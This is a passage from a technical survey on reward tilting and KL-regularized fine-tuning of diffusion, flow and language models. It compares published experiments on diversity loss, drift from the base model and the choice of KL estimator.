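Pachebat and colleagues tested iterative tilting on two equally likely Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with variance ½ in each coordinate. The reward is four times the second coordinate. At λ = 1, tilting by a linear reward shifts a Gaussian by its variance times the reward's slope, so the exact tilt moves both clusters up by 2 and changes nothing else.

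They report the error in the mean and the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gives high density to the test data.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, on base data | 3.28 | 0.004 |
| After 20 small tilts | 6.48 | 1.67 |
| After 50 | 6.94 | 2.20 |
| After 100 | 7.23 | 2.16 |
| After 200 | 6.34 | 1.59 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method recovers the target. A model that matched the base or the tilt exactly would have a negative log-likelihood of 2.83 on data from that same distribution. If tuning had no effect, a model that matched the base would score 6.83 on data from the tilt, and the squared error in its mean would be 2 if averaged over the two coordinates. The tuned models score about the same as this.

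The scores could also come from comparing the samples with base data by mistake, since even a perfectly tuned model would then score 6.83 and 2. Pachebat and colleagues write that the error in the learned score converged at each tilt, which makes a mistake in the comparison more likely than a failure of the method. In either case, the table doesn't confirm that the samples match the tilt. It also shows no steady gain from using more tilts, although the training time rose from 35 to 356 seconds.

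### From one Gaussian to a checkerboard

Dandapanthula and Boffi first checked their formulas for plug-in guidance on a single Gaussian with variance ½ in each of two coordinates. The reward was −‖x − a‖² with a = (0, 2.5), and λ was 3. In the second coordinate, the exact tilt has mean 1.88 and variance 0.125, while the formula for one-sample guidance gives 3.07 and 0.025. A plot of 200 guided samples showed the predicted concentration. Using more samples per step didn't help, but damping restored the tilt.

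The pattern was the same for mixtures with correlated coordinates, unequal weights or off-centre clusters. A reward with two peaks has no closed-form solution, so the experiment replaced the exact correction with a plug-in estimate using 1,000 samples per step. Damping only partly corrected the error in that case.

Their checkerboard test has many separate modes. The base distribution is uniform on 18 filled squares, and the reward is a smooth bump centred at c = (0.5, 0.5),

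r(x) = exp(−‖x − c‖²/4.5), with λ = 10.

Rejection sampling gives exact samples from the tilt. On a six-by-six board with squares of side 1, it keeps about one draw in twenty.

The covariance trace, which is the sum of the two coordinates' variances, measures spread. The base row below gives the trace calculated for that board. The other traces come from Dandapanthula and Boffi and use 5,000 samples per condition.

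| Samples | Covariance trace | Standard deviation per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.00 | 1.73 |
| Exact tilt | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Plug-in, eight samples per step | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Plug-in, one sample per step | 1.93 | 0.98 |

Plug-in guidance made the single Gaussian too narrow, but here it leaves the samples too spread out. A uniform distribution on one square has a covariance trace of only 0.17, so most of the excess comes from samples in the wrong squares. Integrating over the same board gives a mean reward of 0.35 for the base and 0.91 for the exact tilt. A method that leaves too many samples far from c will therefore also tend to have a lower mean reward than the tilt.

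Best-of-n sampling can choose between squares, and Dandapanthula and Boffi report that combining it with damping brings the samples much closer to the exact tilt. The trace alone couldn't show this, because a few distant samples and an overly tight central cluster could together give the right value. The comparison also includes some network error, since the guided samples come from a learned velocity field and the exact samples come from the ideal board.

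### Twenty-five clusters and a misplaced exponential

The best-known test of trajectory balance produced a misleading result. In *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024) used a base model with 25 Gaussian clusters in the plane and a reward that removes all but nine of them. In their plots, trajectory balance came close to the target, while reinforcement learning was inaccurate with a tuned KL penalty and collapsed onto a few clusters without one. They described the reinforcement learning methods as biased and prone to mode collapse.

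Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, traced the inaccuracy to different uses of the word "reward", which means the weight exp(λr(x)) in work on GFlowNets and r(x) in reinforcement learning. The KL-regularized baseline had been given the weight as its reward, and its optimum exponentiates the reward again. With the penalty weight of 1 used in the test, its target distribution was therefore proportional to p(x)exp(exp(r(x))).

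Suppose the weight is 1 on the nine clusters to keep and 0 on the other sixteen. The correct tilt leaves the sixteen empty. The extra exponential changes the two weights to e and 1, so even an algorithm that optimized this objective perfectly would leave 40% of the samples in those sixteen clusters and look inaccurate.

Deleu and colleagues reran the test with the right reward, and the simple policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE recovered the target as accurately as trajectory balance. They also trained it on the exploratory trajectories used for trajectory balance, so the rerun doesn't separate the effect of exploration from that of the reward. But the wrong reward alone was enough to move the optimum. Both papers show accuracy only in plots and report no distance to the target.

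### Particles with a known energy

Potaptchik and colleagues tested Tilt Matching on a physical system and reported numerical distances. In a Lennard-Jones system, particles repel each other at short range and attract each other further apart. Physics gives the density of an arrangement x as exp(−E(x)) up to a constant, where E is the energy. They started from samples at a high temperature T, with density proportional to exp(−E(x)/T), and used the reward

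r(x) = E(x)/T − E(x).

At λ = 1, the tilt is exactly the target density.

With 13 particles, the Wasserstein-2 distance between the energies from Tilt Matching and the correct ones was 0.88, compared with 1.99 for the best competing method. With 55 particles, the distance was 26.4, compared with 28.1, so most of the advantage had disappeared. The error was also thirty times as large as with 13 particles, but energies vary more in a larger system, so the two sizes are not directly comparable. On a second distance, which compares the arrangements themselves, Tilt Matching was only slightly ahead, with 1.54 against 1.59 for 13 particles and 3.98 against 4.00 for 55.

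The team also measured the effective sample size. Each of the model's n samples gets a weight w_i, the target density divided by the model's density, and the effective sample size as a fraction of n is

(Σw_i)² / (n·Σw_i²).

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the n samples, equals 1 if all the weights are equal and falls to 1/n if a single sample has all the weight. Tilt Matching reached 0.507 with 13 particles, and the best earlier result in the comparison was 0.231. If the fraction is accurate, the KL divergence from the target to the model is at most log(1/0.507), or 0.68.

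This measure is too high if the model never produces some kind of arrangement, because no sample then has the large weight that would reveal the gap. The energy distances provide a separate check, because the correct energies come from molecular dynamics simulations. For 55 particles, Potaptchik and colleagues found that the effective sample size required too much computation, since the model's density depends on the divergence of its velocity field.

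### Reweighting samples from an image model

No formula gives the tilt of a real image model, but base samples can still provide estimates of averages under it. Draw x_1, …, x_N from the base model and give each sample the weight

w_i = exp(λr(x_i)) / Σ_j exp(λr(x_j)).

The sum Σw_i f(x_i) then estimates the tilted average of any feature f, such as the reward or the share of realistic images. This requires only samples and their rewards.

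Here the effective sample size is 1/Σw_i², and it measures how much information the base samples contain about the tilt. In the particle test it measured how close the trained model was to the target.

In *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026) estimated tilts of an ImageNet model this way for 24 classes, using 1,024 base samples per class. The reward was an aesthetic score divided by its standard deviation over base samples. At λ = 3.5, the effective sample size averaged 18 per class, and they did not estimate stronger tilts.

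A Gaussian calculation explains the rapid loss. If the rewards within a class are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the mean reward under the tilt is λs standard deviations above the base mean, and the effective sample size is about N·exp(−λ²s²).

| λs | Effective sample size from 1,024 | Base samples needed for an effective size of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 377 | 51 |
| 2 | 19 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 150,000 |
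| 4 | 0.0001 | 170 million |

The reported average of 18 is close to the value at λs = 2. The measured effective sample size can't fall below 1, so values below 1 in the table mean that the estimate has failed. The highest of 1,024 Gaussian rewards is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a weighted average can't exceed the highest value in the sample. As λ grows, nearly all the weight moves to the picture with the highest reward, so the estimate levels off while the mean reward under the true tilt keeps rising.

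The effective sample size depends on how widely λr varies among base samples, not directly on the number of pixels. A reward that adds up many independent features varies more. In the running example, the effective sample size is 26% of the number drawn. For ten independent copies, it is that fraction to the tenth power, or roughly one in 800,000. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues reject training losses based on importance weights for the related reason that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the dimension of the process.

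### What the image estimates revealed

Karczewski and colleagues tested a model that generates an image together with its CLIP embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the image's content. Because the aesthetic score is linear in this embedding, they could sample the tilt by shifting the denoiser's inputs, as in the lemma on linear rewards, without fine-tuning for that reward.

Up to λ = 3.5, the images matched the reweighting estimates in aesthetic score, which rose from 4.71 to 5.37, and in precision (the share of generated images that closely resemble a real image of the same class), which fell from 0.62 to 0.59. With an effective sample size of 18, the estimated mean for one class has a standard error of about a quarter of the tilt's standard deviation. Averaging over 24 classes reduces the standard error to about 5% of that standard deviation, so the agreement is good evidence about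 the average but not about any single class.

The embeddings did not match as well. Because they all have the same length, one coefficient in the shift has no effect on the exact tilt, but it does change the learned denoiser's inputs. At the value the team chose, 0.01, the embeddings' aesthetic scores were higher than under the exact tilt, even though the scores of the finished images agreed. Values from 0.03 to 0.1 followed the tilt more closely, but fewer of the images belonged to the requested class. Two methods that are equivalent in theory can therefore give different samples from the same network, and the difference could be measured here because the correct tilt was known.

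One could use the same base samples to test any model fine-tuned with this reward, provided λ is small enough. The check would detect the total error but would not separate the method's bias from incomplete learning.

A second experiment by Karczewski and colleagues isolates the learning error. They trained the molecule generator MolGPT with a conditional objective whose optimum is the exact tilt by a predicted chemical property. MolGPT builds a molecule one symbol at a time and computes the molecule's exact probability, so they could estimate the KL divergence from the model to the tilt. This divergence was about half that of the untilted model. Because the objective has the correct optimum, the remaining error comes from imperfect learning. Even with the tilt set to zero, the trained generator had a KL divergence of 3.75 from the unconditional reference model.

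## What happens to image models in practice

Developers usually tune text-to-image models with reward scales far too large to estimate the correct tilt by reweighting base samples. They therefore judge a tuned model by its reward, the variety of its pictures for each prompt, and its drift from the base. Any one of these can mislead when reported alone, because an untouched base model has no drift and a model that repeats one excellent picture for each prompt has a high reward.

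### Measuring diversity and drift

The usual diversity measure relies on DreamSim, a neural network whose distances between pictures agree well with people's judgments of similarity. It turns a picture x into a vector z(x), which Passaro and colleagues scale to length 1. Diversity is the average of 1 − z(x)·z(x') over pairs of pictures generated from the same prompt. It is 0 if all the pictures for a prompt have the same vector.

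For drift, they use the Fréchet distance between tuned and base pictures,

‖μ_q − μ_p‖² + tr(Σ_q + Σ_p − 2(Σ_p^½ Σ_q Σ_p^½)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of picture features under the tuned model q and the base p. With features from the image classifier Inception-v3, this is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). Published FIDs usually compare generated pictures with real photographs, but Passaro and colleagues compare 64 tuned pictures with 64 base pictures for each prompt and average over prompts. This isolates the change that tuning caused. The distance sees only means and covariances, so it is not a substitute for the KL divergence. With 64 pictures and about 2,000 features, the covariance estimates are also poor. The resulting values run above 100, and only comparisons between models mean much. The tables give no distance between two independent batches of base pictures,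 which would show how much of each value is sampling noise.

Preference models such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 predict which pictures people will like, and CLIPScore measures agreement with the prompt. All four score one picture at a time, so they can't detect repetition across pictures. When Passaro and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a weak penalty, ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 in the first 30 training steps, while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179.

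### Adjoint matching and its baselines

The 2024 comparison by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used a flow model that they had pretrained on licensed pictures. The reward was ImageReward multiplied by λ. Each method trained on 40,000 prompts for roughly the same time, and the team evaluated it on 1,000 others, with three runs per method. These are the results for sampling without noise:

| Model | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
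|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 27.8 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Discrete adjoint, λ = 12,500 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Continuous adjoint, λ = 12,500 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
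| Adjoint matching, λ = 2,500 | 31.6 | 19.7 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

None of the four columns reports the reward used in training, so the first three show how well the improvement carries over to other scores. The comparison doesn't measure drift.

Every method that raised HPSv2 also reduced diversity, but by different amounts. Three of the fine-tuned models have nearly the same HPSv2 score, between 24.1 and 24.4. Their diversity scores are 39.9 for adjoint matching with λ = 2,500, 36.5 for DRaFT-40, and 27.4 for DRaFT-1, which differentiates through only the last sampling step.

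The nominal values of λ are so large that, at the optimum for λ = 12,500, an advantage of 0.01 in ImageReward multiplies a picture's odds by e¹²⁵. Yet raising λ from 1,000 to 12,500 changed the scores only moderately, which suggests that training stopped long before the model reached its optimum. The two other adjoint methods provide stronger evidence, because they minimize the same objective as adjoint matching with the same memoryless noise and therefore have the same optimum at λ = 12,500. The three methods produced diversities of 53.4, 48.4 and 37.2, so at least two of them had not reached that optimum.

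Training time therefore still affected the result, as it does for DRaFT, but the reward scale λ gave better control. In plots of diversity against the other scores, adjoint matching at different values of λ had better trade-offs than DRaFT-1 stopped at different times.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also sampled every model with memoryless noise. In theory the noise doesn't change the distribution of finished images, but the base model's CLIPScore was 28.3 without it and only 24.2 with it. The KL penalty is defined relative to the noisy sampler, so it keeps the tuned model close to the worse of the two base distributions. After adjoint matching with λ = 12,500, the scores were 31.7 without noise and 30.6 with it. Some of the improvement under noise may come from correcting sampling errors rather than from tilting toward human preferences.

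### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3

Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo repeated the experiment on two public models. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with λ from 1 to 100 and Stable Diffusion 3 with λ from 100 to 1,000, again using ImageReward. They generated ten pictures for each of 100 validation prompts and plotted ImageReward, CLIPScore and HPSv2 against DreamSim diversity. The plots showed the same trade-off between quality and variety as in 2024, so the trade-off isn't limited to one private model. They didn't measure drift in this experiment either.

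The best noise level for sampling depended on the model. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, sampling without noise gave better ImageReward and HPSv2 scores, while memoryless noise gave better CLIPScores. With Stable Diffusion 3, most of the best trade-offs came from memoryless noise. These differences come from errors in the network or from finite sampling steps, so they show that the models miss the ideal result, but they don't measure how far off the models are.

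Reweighting base samples could test only the weakest of these tilts. Suppose ImageReward has a standard deviation of 0.5 among the base model's pictures for one prompt. By the Gaussian rule from the previous section, 1,000 reweighted base pictures give as much information as about 780 pictures drawn from the tilted distribution at λ = 1. At λ = 10, it takes about 70 billion base pictures to match one picture from the tilted distribution.

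### A reward that depends on the other pictures

Passaro and colleagues keep the usual penalty on changes in velocity for stability but add another, R(q), which acts directly on the distribution q of finished pictures. With ω for its weight, the ideal objective is to maximize

E_q[r] − ωR(q) − (1/λ)KL(q‖p).

To optimize it, they need a separate number for each picture. Let b(x;q) be the rate at which R(q) falls when q gains a little probability at x. If R is convex, the optimum satisfies

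q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ[r(x) + ωb(x;q)]).

This is a tilt whose reward includes a bonus that depends on the solution itself. The algorithm, called Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), estimates the bonus from the current model's pictures and adds it to each picture's reward. It never differentiates the bonus, so it also works with rewards that have no gradient.

They try three bonuses. The first comes from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between distributions:

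b(x;q) = E_{x'∼q}[‖x − x'‖^1.75] − E_{y∼p}[‖x − y‖^1.75].

The first term favours pictures that differ from the tuned model's other pictures, and the second favours pictures close to the base model's. If q = p, the terms cancel and every bonus is zero. The distances use Stable Diffusion's compressed representation, with eight base pictures per prompt. The second bonus comes from the Fréchet distance and lowers the reward of pictures that move the average features or their covariance away from the base model's. The third bonus, −z(x)·E_{x'∼q}[z(x')], favours diversity as measured by DreamSim, without pulling pictures toward the base model's.

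Suppose the four pictures with aesthetic scores from earlier have nothing in common, so that z(x)·z(x') is 1 for two copies of the same picture and 0 otherwise. The DreamSim bonus is then −q(x).

| | Score | Tilt, λ = 3 | λ = 3 with bonus, ω = 1 | Tilt, λ = 2.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 5 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| Picture B | 6 | 0.119 | 0.230 | 0.229 |
| Picture C | 6 | 0.079 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
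| Picture D | 7 | 0.794 | 0.564 | 0.577 |
| Mean score | | 6.79 | 6.54 | 6.54 |
| Chance that two samples differ | | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The bonus makes the samples much more varied than the tilt with λ = 3, but an ordinary tilt with a smaller λ gives almost the same variety at the same mean score. Nearly all of the added variety therefore comes from accepting a lower reward. The bonus also changes the ratio of B to C from 1.5 to 1.29, even though B and C have the same score, so the resulting distribution no longer preserves the base model's proportions within a reward level.

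This is why comparisons at equal reward matter. At a given mean reward, a distributional bonus can't achieve a lower KL divergence from the base model than the exact tilt, but it can still improve diversity or compensate for a training method that doesn't reach the exact tilt.

Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM), the method that Passaro and colleagues build on, does miss the exact tilt. RAM mixes finished images with fresh noise and moves the velocity toward images with above-average rewards and away from the others. A second term, with weight β, pulls the velocity back toward the base model's. The velocity stops changing when its difference from the base at a noisy point is proportional to the covariance between the reward and X_1 − X_0 under the tuned model. Under the Tilt Matching equation, the exact difference is the integral of these covariances over reward scales from 0 to λ. In the running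 example at t = 0, the covariance falls from 4 under the base to 0.44 under the tilt, and the exact difference is 1.33. RAM also divides rewards by their standard deviation, so its effective λ changes during training. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type use a biased gradient but find them effective.

### Results at equal reward

The experiments tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. The other uses optical character recognition (OCR) to check the text in a picture. Each method was evaluated at the first checkpoint that reached a given reward, using three training runs. Diversity and drift were also measured on DrawBench, a set of general prompts not used in training.

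| Method | Task reward | FID from base | Diversity | DrawBench FID | DrawBench diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GenEval** | | | | | |
| Base | 0.63 | – | 0.302 | – | 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 114 | 0.155 | 126 | 0.189 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 0.95 | 113 | 0.184 | 122 | 0.214 |
| With MMD bonus | 0.95 | 111 | 0.200 | 121 | 0.224 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 0.96 | 120 | 0.174 | 126 | 0.213 |
| With MMD bonus | 0.96 | 111 | 0.196 | 122 | 0.221 |
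| With Fréchet bonus | 0.96 | 112 | 0.193 | 120 | 0.223 |
| With DreamSim bonus | 0.96 | 114 | 0.225 | 124 | 0.240 |
| **OCR** | | | | | |
| Base | 0.59 | – | 0.258 | – | 0.274 |
| RAM, β = 5 | 0.96 | 137 | 0.192 | 97 | 0.252 |
| With MMD bonus | 0.96 | 125 | 0.197 | 95 | 0.261 |
| With Fréchet bonus | 0.96 | 121 | 0.213 | 95 | 0.255 |
| With DreamSim bonus | 0.96 | 136 | 0.224 | 99 | 0.281 |

At a GenEval reward of 0.96, the bonuses raised diversity by 11% to 29% and lowered FID by 5% to 8%, while making each training step take 3% to 9% longer. The advantage was smaller at 0.95, where the difference in FID between RAM with β = 3 and the MMD version was within the variation between runs. Even the most diverse version lost about a quarter of the base model's diversity on GenEval prompts.

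A model's drift from the base does not always predict its diversity. Flow-GRPO, tested with a single released checkpoint, stayed about as close to the base as RAM with β = 3 but produced less varied pictures. The OCR model with the DreamSim bonus was more diverse on DrawBench than the base, which is also a departure from the base distribution, though many users would welcome it.

Adding more preference rewards didn't solve the problem. A version of DiffusionNFT trained on several rewards scored 1.48 on ImageReward for the GenEval prompts, compared with 0.84 for the base model. But its diversity was only 0.102, and it had drifted further than the GenEval-only version, measured with features from the vision model DINOv2.

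### The limited range of the KL penalty

Raising β is the simplest way to keep more of the base model, but it worked only within a narrow range. On GenEval, all three runs with β = 2 reached 0.96, while β = 3 reliably reached only 0.95. With β = 4, every run peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then declined, and one collapsed. On OCR, strong penalties slowed training without making it unstable, and the reward peaked at 0.950 for β = 8 and 0.923 for β = 12.

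Weak penalties caused different problems. With β = 1 on GenEval, the Fréchet distances varied 3 to 10 times as much between runs as with β = 2 or 3, and not every run reached 0.96. A single OCR run with β = 1 collapsed after its peak.

The expected reward of an exact tilt always rises as the KL penalty weakens, so β = 1 should allow a higher reward than β = 2. In the GenEval runs, β = 1 reached a lower peak reward, and its FID at a reward of 0.95 was 133, compared with 117 for β = 2. A strong penalty should also produce a stable model with a modest reward, rather than a decline after 200 steps. These failures come from the training procedure and limit how much of the base model a developer can keep by adjusting β.

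### Changes outside the training task

The DrawBench columns also provide a limited test of how tuning affects other abilities. Training never computed a reward for these prompts, yet the model drifted as much on them as on the GenEval prompts. The ideal solution treats every prompt separately, but one network serves all prompts, so a change that helps with counting objects can also alter images for an unrelated landscape prompt.

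Whether this spillover did harm depended on the method. RAM with β = 1 on GenEval raised ImageReward on DrawBench from 0.86 to 1.01, while a method called AWM lowered it to 0.57. Tuning for OCR with β = 2 lowered it to 0.71. The evaluation doesn't include the more demanding test of whether the GenEval model can still write text and the OCR model can still count.

Classifier-free guidance makes the drift harder to interpret. It exaggerates the effect of a prompt by replacing the velocity with (1+w)v(x,t|prompt) − w·v(x,t), where v(x,t) is the velocity without the prompt. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found that a larger w improves agreement with the prompt and reduces diversity, and they note that the resulting distribution is poorly understood. Passaro and colleagues used stronger guidance for evaluation than for training, so the images they measured came from a different distribution than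 the one the penalty regularized.

### Training fewer steps, or different ones

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari et al., 2026) is designed to preserve diversity by controlling which denoising steps the training updates. It starts from DDPO, which has no KL penalty, and updates only five of the 20 steps at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20. During training, it also follows four partly finished samples per prompt, drops the unpromising ones and branches the promising ones.

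One experiment tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for CLIPScore and measured diversity with the Inception Score. An image classifier assigns label probabilities to each picture, and the score is the exponential of the average KL divergence from each picture's probabilities to the average over all pictures. Its minimum is 1, when every picture gets the same probabilities. The base model scored only 1.35, so even a small drop covers much of the distance to the minimum. The main image comparisons don't measure drift.

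At an equal Inception Score of about 1.28, the versions that dropped and branched samples had higher CLIPScores than DDPO, including on prompts that the base model handled badly. At comparable reward, DDPO kept more diversity when it updated any five steps instead of all 20. Spreading updates over the whole trajectory also did better than updating only the late steps. DRaFT showed a similar pattern in the 2024 comparison, where differentiating through only the last step gave much less diversity at nearly the same HPSv2 score.

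Neupane and colleagues attribute the benefit of fewer updates to the sampler compressing the space of possible pictures less. For an invertible deterministic sampler, the entropy of the finished pictures equals the entropy of the noise plus the average log-determinant of the map from noise to picture. This log-determinant was 1,605 higher with sparse updates than with full ones. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a picture with 16,384 numbers, so the difference is about 0.1 per number, or a spread about 10% wider in each direction. The two versions were compared at equal computation, not equal reward, so the sparse version may have kept more volume partly because it learned less.

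Newer methods narrow the gap. On prompts about animals, DanceGRPO had a CLIPScore of 0.389 and an Inception Score of 1.275, while iADD had 0.383 and 1.304. Combining iADD with GRPO raised the CLIPScore to 0.413. The combination's Inception Score of 1.294 was slightly below iADD's, but its images varied the most by LPIPS, another perceptual distance. Passaro and colleagues note that LPIPS mainly reflects colour and texture, so it and the Inception Score may measure different kinds of variety.

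Neupane and colleagues ran a test on furnished 3D rooms that bears more directly on conditioning. They rewarded rooms in which a television stand faced a bed, and stopped every method at the same mean reward. The collision measure, which reflects overlap between pieces of furniture, rose from 53.9% for the base model to 59.2% for iADD, 63.4% for DDPO and 64.1% for B²-DiffuRL, a method that trains late steps. The reward didn't include collisions, so the increase is damage to something the base model had learned. They also compared the frequencies of furniture types with those in test scenes that met the same condition, taken from 3D-FRONT, a dataset of furnished 3D rooms. The KL divergence from this reference was 30.5% for the base model and 6.1% for iADD. By this measure, tuning with iADD moved the model toward the distribution that conditioning would give, although the frequencies don't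 measure how the furniture is arranged.

### Three explanations for lost diversity

A tuned model can lose diversity because the tilted distribution is itself narrow at large λ, in which case a developer can lower λ. It can also lose diversity because the method's optimum differs from the tilted distribution, which calls for a different method, or because training stopped before reaching the optimum, which calls for longer or better optimization.

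A rough calculation suggests that the tilt alone doesn't explain the GenEval results. If the reward is pass or fail and the base model passes 63% of the time on every prompt, a tilt with λ = 2.4 passes 95% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base is only 0.29, and it could leave 68% of the pictures unchanged. Diversity would fall sharply only if passing pictures were much more alike than failing ones. The tuned models that reached this reward lost 28% to 69% of their diversity.

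Real pass rates differ between prompts, and GenEval-style rewards can give partial credit. A prompt on which the base passes 1% of the time needs a KL divergence of about 4.2 to reach 95%, which could reduce variety much more. On prompts the base almost always passes, the exact tilt hardly changes the outputs. Measuring diversity separately on these prompts would show whether training is narrowing the model for no gain in reward.

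A more direct test compares pictures with equal reward. An exact tilt keeps the base model's distribution within each reward level, whatever the value of λ. For each prompt, a researcher could therefore compare the diversity of passing pictures from the base and tuned models. If the tuned model's passing pictures are less varied, a large λ can't be the reason. The test needs a base model that sometimes passes, which makes GenEval well suited to it. The test can't show whether the method's optimum is wrong or training stopped too soon.

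To separate those two, a researcher can fix the penalty and keep training, with one run starting from the base model and another from a model that is already too narrow. If both runs settle at the same distribution, starting conditions and early stopping are unlikely to explain the result. Another check is whether different algorithms with the same theoretical optimum reach the same distribution, which the three adjoint methods in the 2024 comparison do not.

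Stopping every method at the same reward shows how much variety a user loses for a given improvement. It doesn't show why the variety is lost, because one method may be near its optimum and another far from it. A sweep over λ has the same weakness if every run stops after a fixed time. Once the runs have settled, the sweep is a useful test, because the expected reward must rise with λ if the models are exact tilts. When λ is small enough, reweighting images from the base model also gives estimates of the expected reward and diversity at each λ. If a settled model still disagrees with those estimates, either the training method is biased or the network can't represent the tilt. Trying a larger network would help distinguish the two.

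## Evidence from language models, which have no starting noise

In image experiments, the starting noise is one of several possible explanations for a missed tilt. Autoregressive language models have no starting noise. They write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the text so far. Every run for a given prompt starts from the same state, so initial value bias cannot arise.

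The difference between path KL and endpoint KL also disappears. Many denoising trajectories can end at the same picture, but a finished text records every step that produced it. The KL divergence between two models' texts is therefore the sum of their token-by-token differences:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[Σ_t log(q(x_t|x_<t) / p(x_t|x_<t))],

where x_<t is the text before token t. The result also covers models that reason at length before giving an answer a, when the reward depends only on the answer. All the reasoning that leads to a has the same weight exp(λr(a)), so the answers themselves follow the tilt p(a)exp(λr(a))/Z.

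To produce the tilt, the tuned model has to reweight each token's probability by the exponentiated change in soft value, as the ideal sampler does with each denoising step. If the model fails to produce the tilt, the network may be unable to represent the reweighted probabilities, or training may have used the wrong gradient or not reached the optimum.

A language model can compute the exact probability of any text, which allows a direct test of whether the tuned model q matches the tilt of the base model p. If it does, log q(x) − log p(x) − λr(x) has the same value, −log Z, for every text x that answers a given prompt. Any variation in this value among the tuned model's samples is a departure from the tilt, but the test misses texts that the model has stopped producing. The large-model studies below don't report this test; they report accuracy, coverage or distance from the base.

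### Matching a distribution

Researchers treated fine-tuning as distribution matching before the current reasoning models existed. In his thesis, Korbak compares KL-regularized training with distributional policy gradients, a method that minimizes KL(p*‖q) instead of KL(q‖p*). The target can be any distribution that a developer can write down up to a normalizing constant. For example, the developer can require that half of all texts mention women, which is hard to express as a score for a single text.

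If P(x) is the target without its normalizing constant Z, each update changes the log-probability of a sampled text in proportion to P(x)/q(x) − Z. The updates raise the probability of texts that are too rare, lower it for texts that are too common, and vanish at the target. Korbak introduced subtracting Z, which made training more stable with small batches and helped the models meet their constraints better. The algorithm also estimates KL(p*‖q) as it runs and replaces the model that generates its samples only when this distance falls.

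With an unrestricted network and perfect optimization, both directions of the KL divergence lead to the same distribution, but they lead to different ones when the network can't represent the target.

### A network that cannot represent the tilt

Dymetman built an example with 27 possible texts, each three tokens long from a vocabulary of three. A text is valid, with reward 1, if its first and last tokens match. The base model produces valid texts 35% of the time. The tuned model can use only the second token, not the first, to choose the third. Dymetman trained it with exact gradients, so sampling noise did not affect the training.

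| λ | Entropy | Most probable texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | One text at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 |
| 5 | 1.10 | Three texts that repeat a single token, 97% together |
| 10 | 0.22 | One text at 97% |
| 100 | 0.04 | One text at 99.6% |

The base model conditioned on validity has an entropy of about 2.0. At large λ, the tuned model's total variation distance from this conditioned model settled near 0.67, while another model with the same limitation reached 0.37. A distance of 0.37 implies that at least 63% of that model's texts are valid, so it is a reasonable compromise between validity and variety. The model with the same limitation that minimizes the KL divergence in the other direction is a worse compromise, because it keeps much more variety but only 39% of its texts are valid, hardly more than under the base.

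Making the network able to represent the target did not fully solve the problem, because exact gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at large λ. Starting from a solution for a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse, which supports raising λ gradually, as Tilt Matching does.

A smaller calculation shows how gradient ascent loses variety. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.7. The model has one adjustable logit (an unnormalized log-probability) per answer, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward with no penalty. The gradient for each correct answer's logit is that answer's probability times the current probability of a wrong answer, so the more common correct answer grows faster. The ratio between the two correct answers rises from 2 to about 5 when 90% of answers are correct, and to about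 14 at 99%. Conditioning on correctness would have kept it at 2. A KL penalty moves the ratio back toward 2, but its effect on a rare answer's logit is also proportional to that answer's probability, so recovery is slow.

### Estimating the KL penalty

A developer can't sum over all possible texts, so training estimates the KL divergence from sampled ones. The plain estimate, k1, is log(q(x)/p(x)). A popular alternative,

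k3 = log(q(x)/p(x)) + p(x)/q(x) − 1,

has the same average under q, because p(x)/q(x) averages to 1, and usually less noise. But an accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for a given text and the chance of sampling that text, so for either estimate k

∇KL(q‖p) = E_q[∇k + k∇log q].

Adding k to the training loss and differentiating gives only the first term, while subtracting k from the reward gives only the second. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the four combinations, applying the estimates token by token.

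| Estimate and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | That of KL(p‖q), token by token | Stable, with lower scores |

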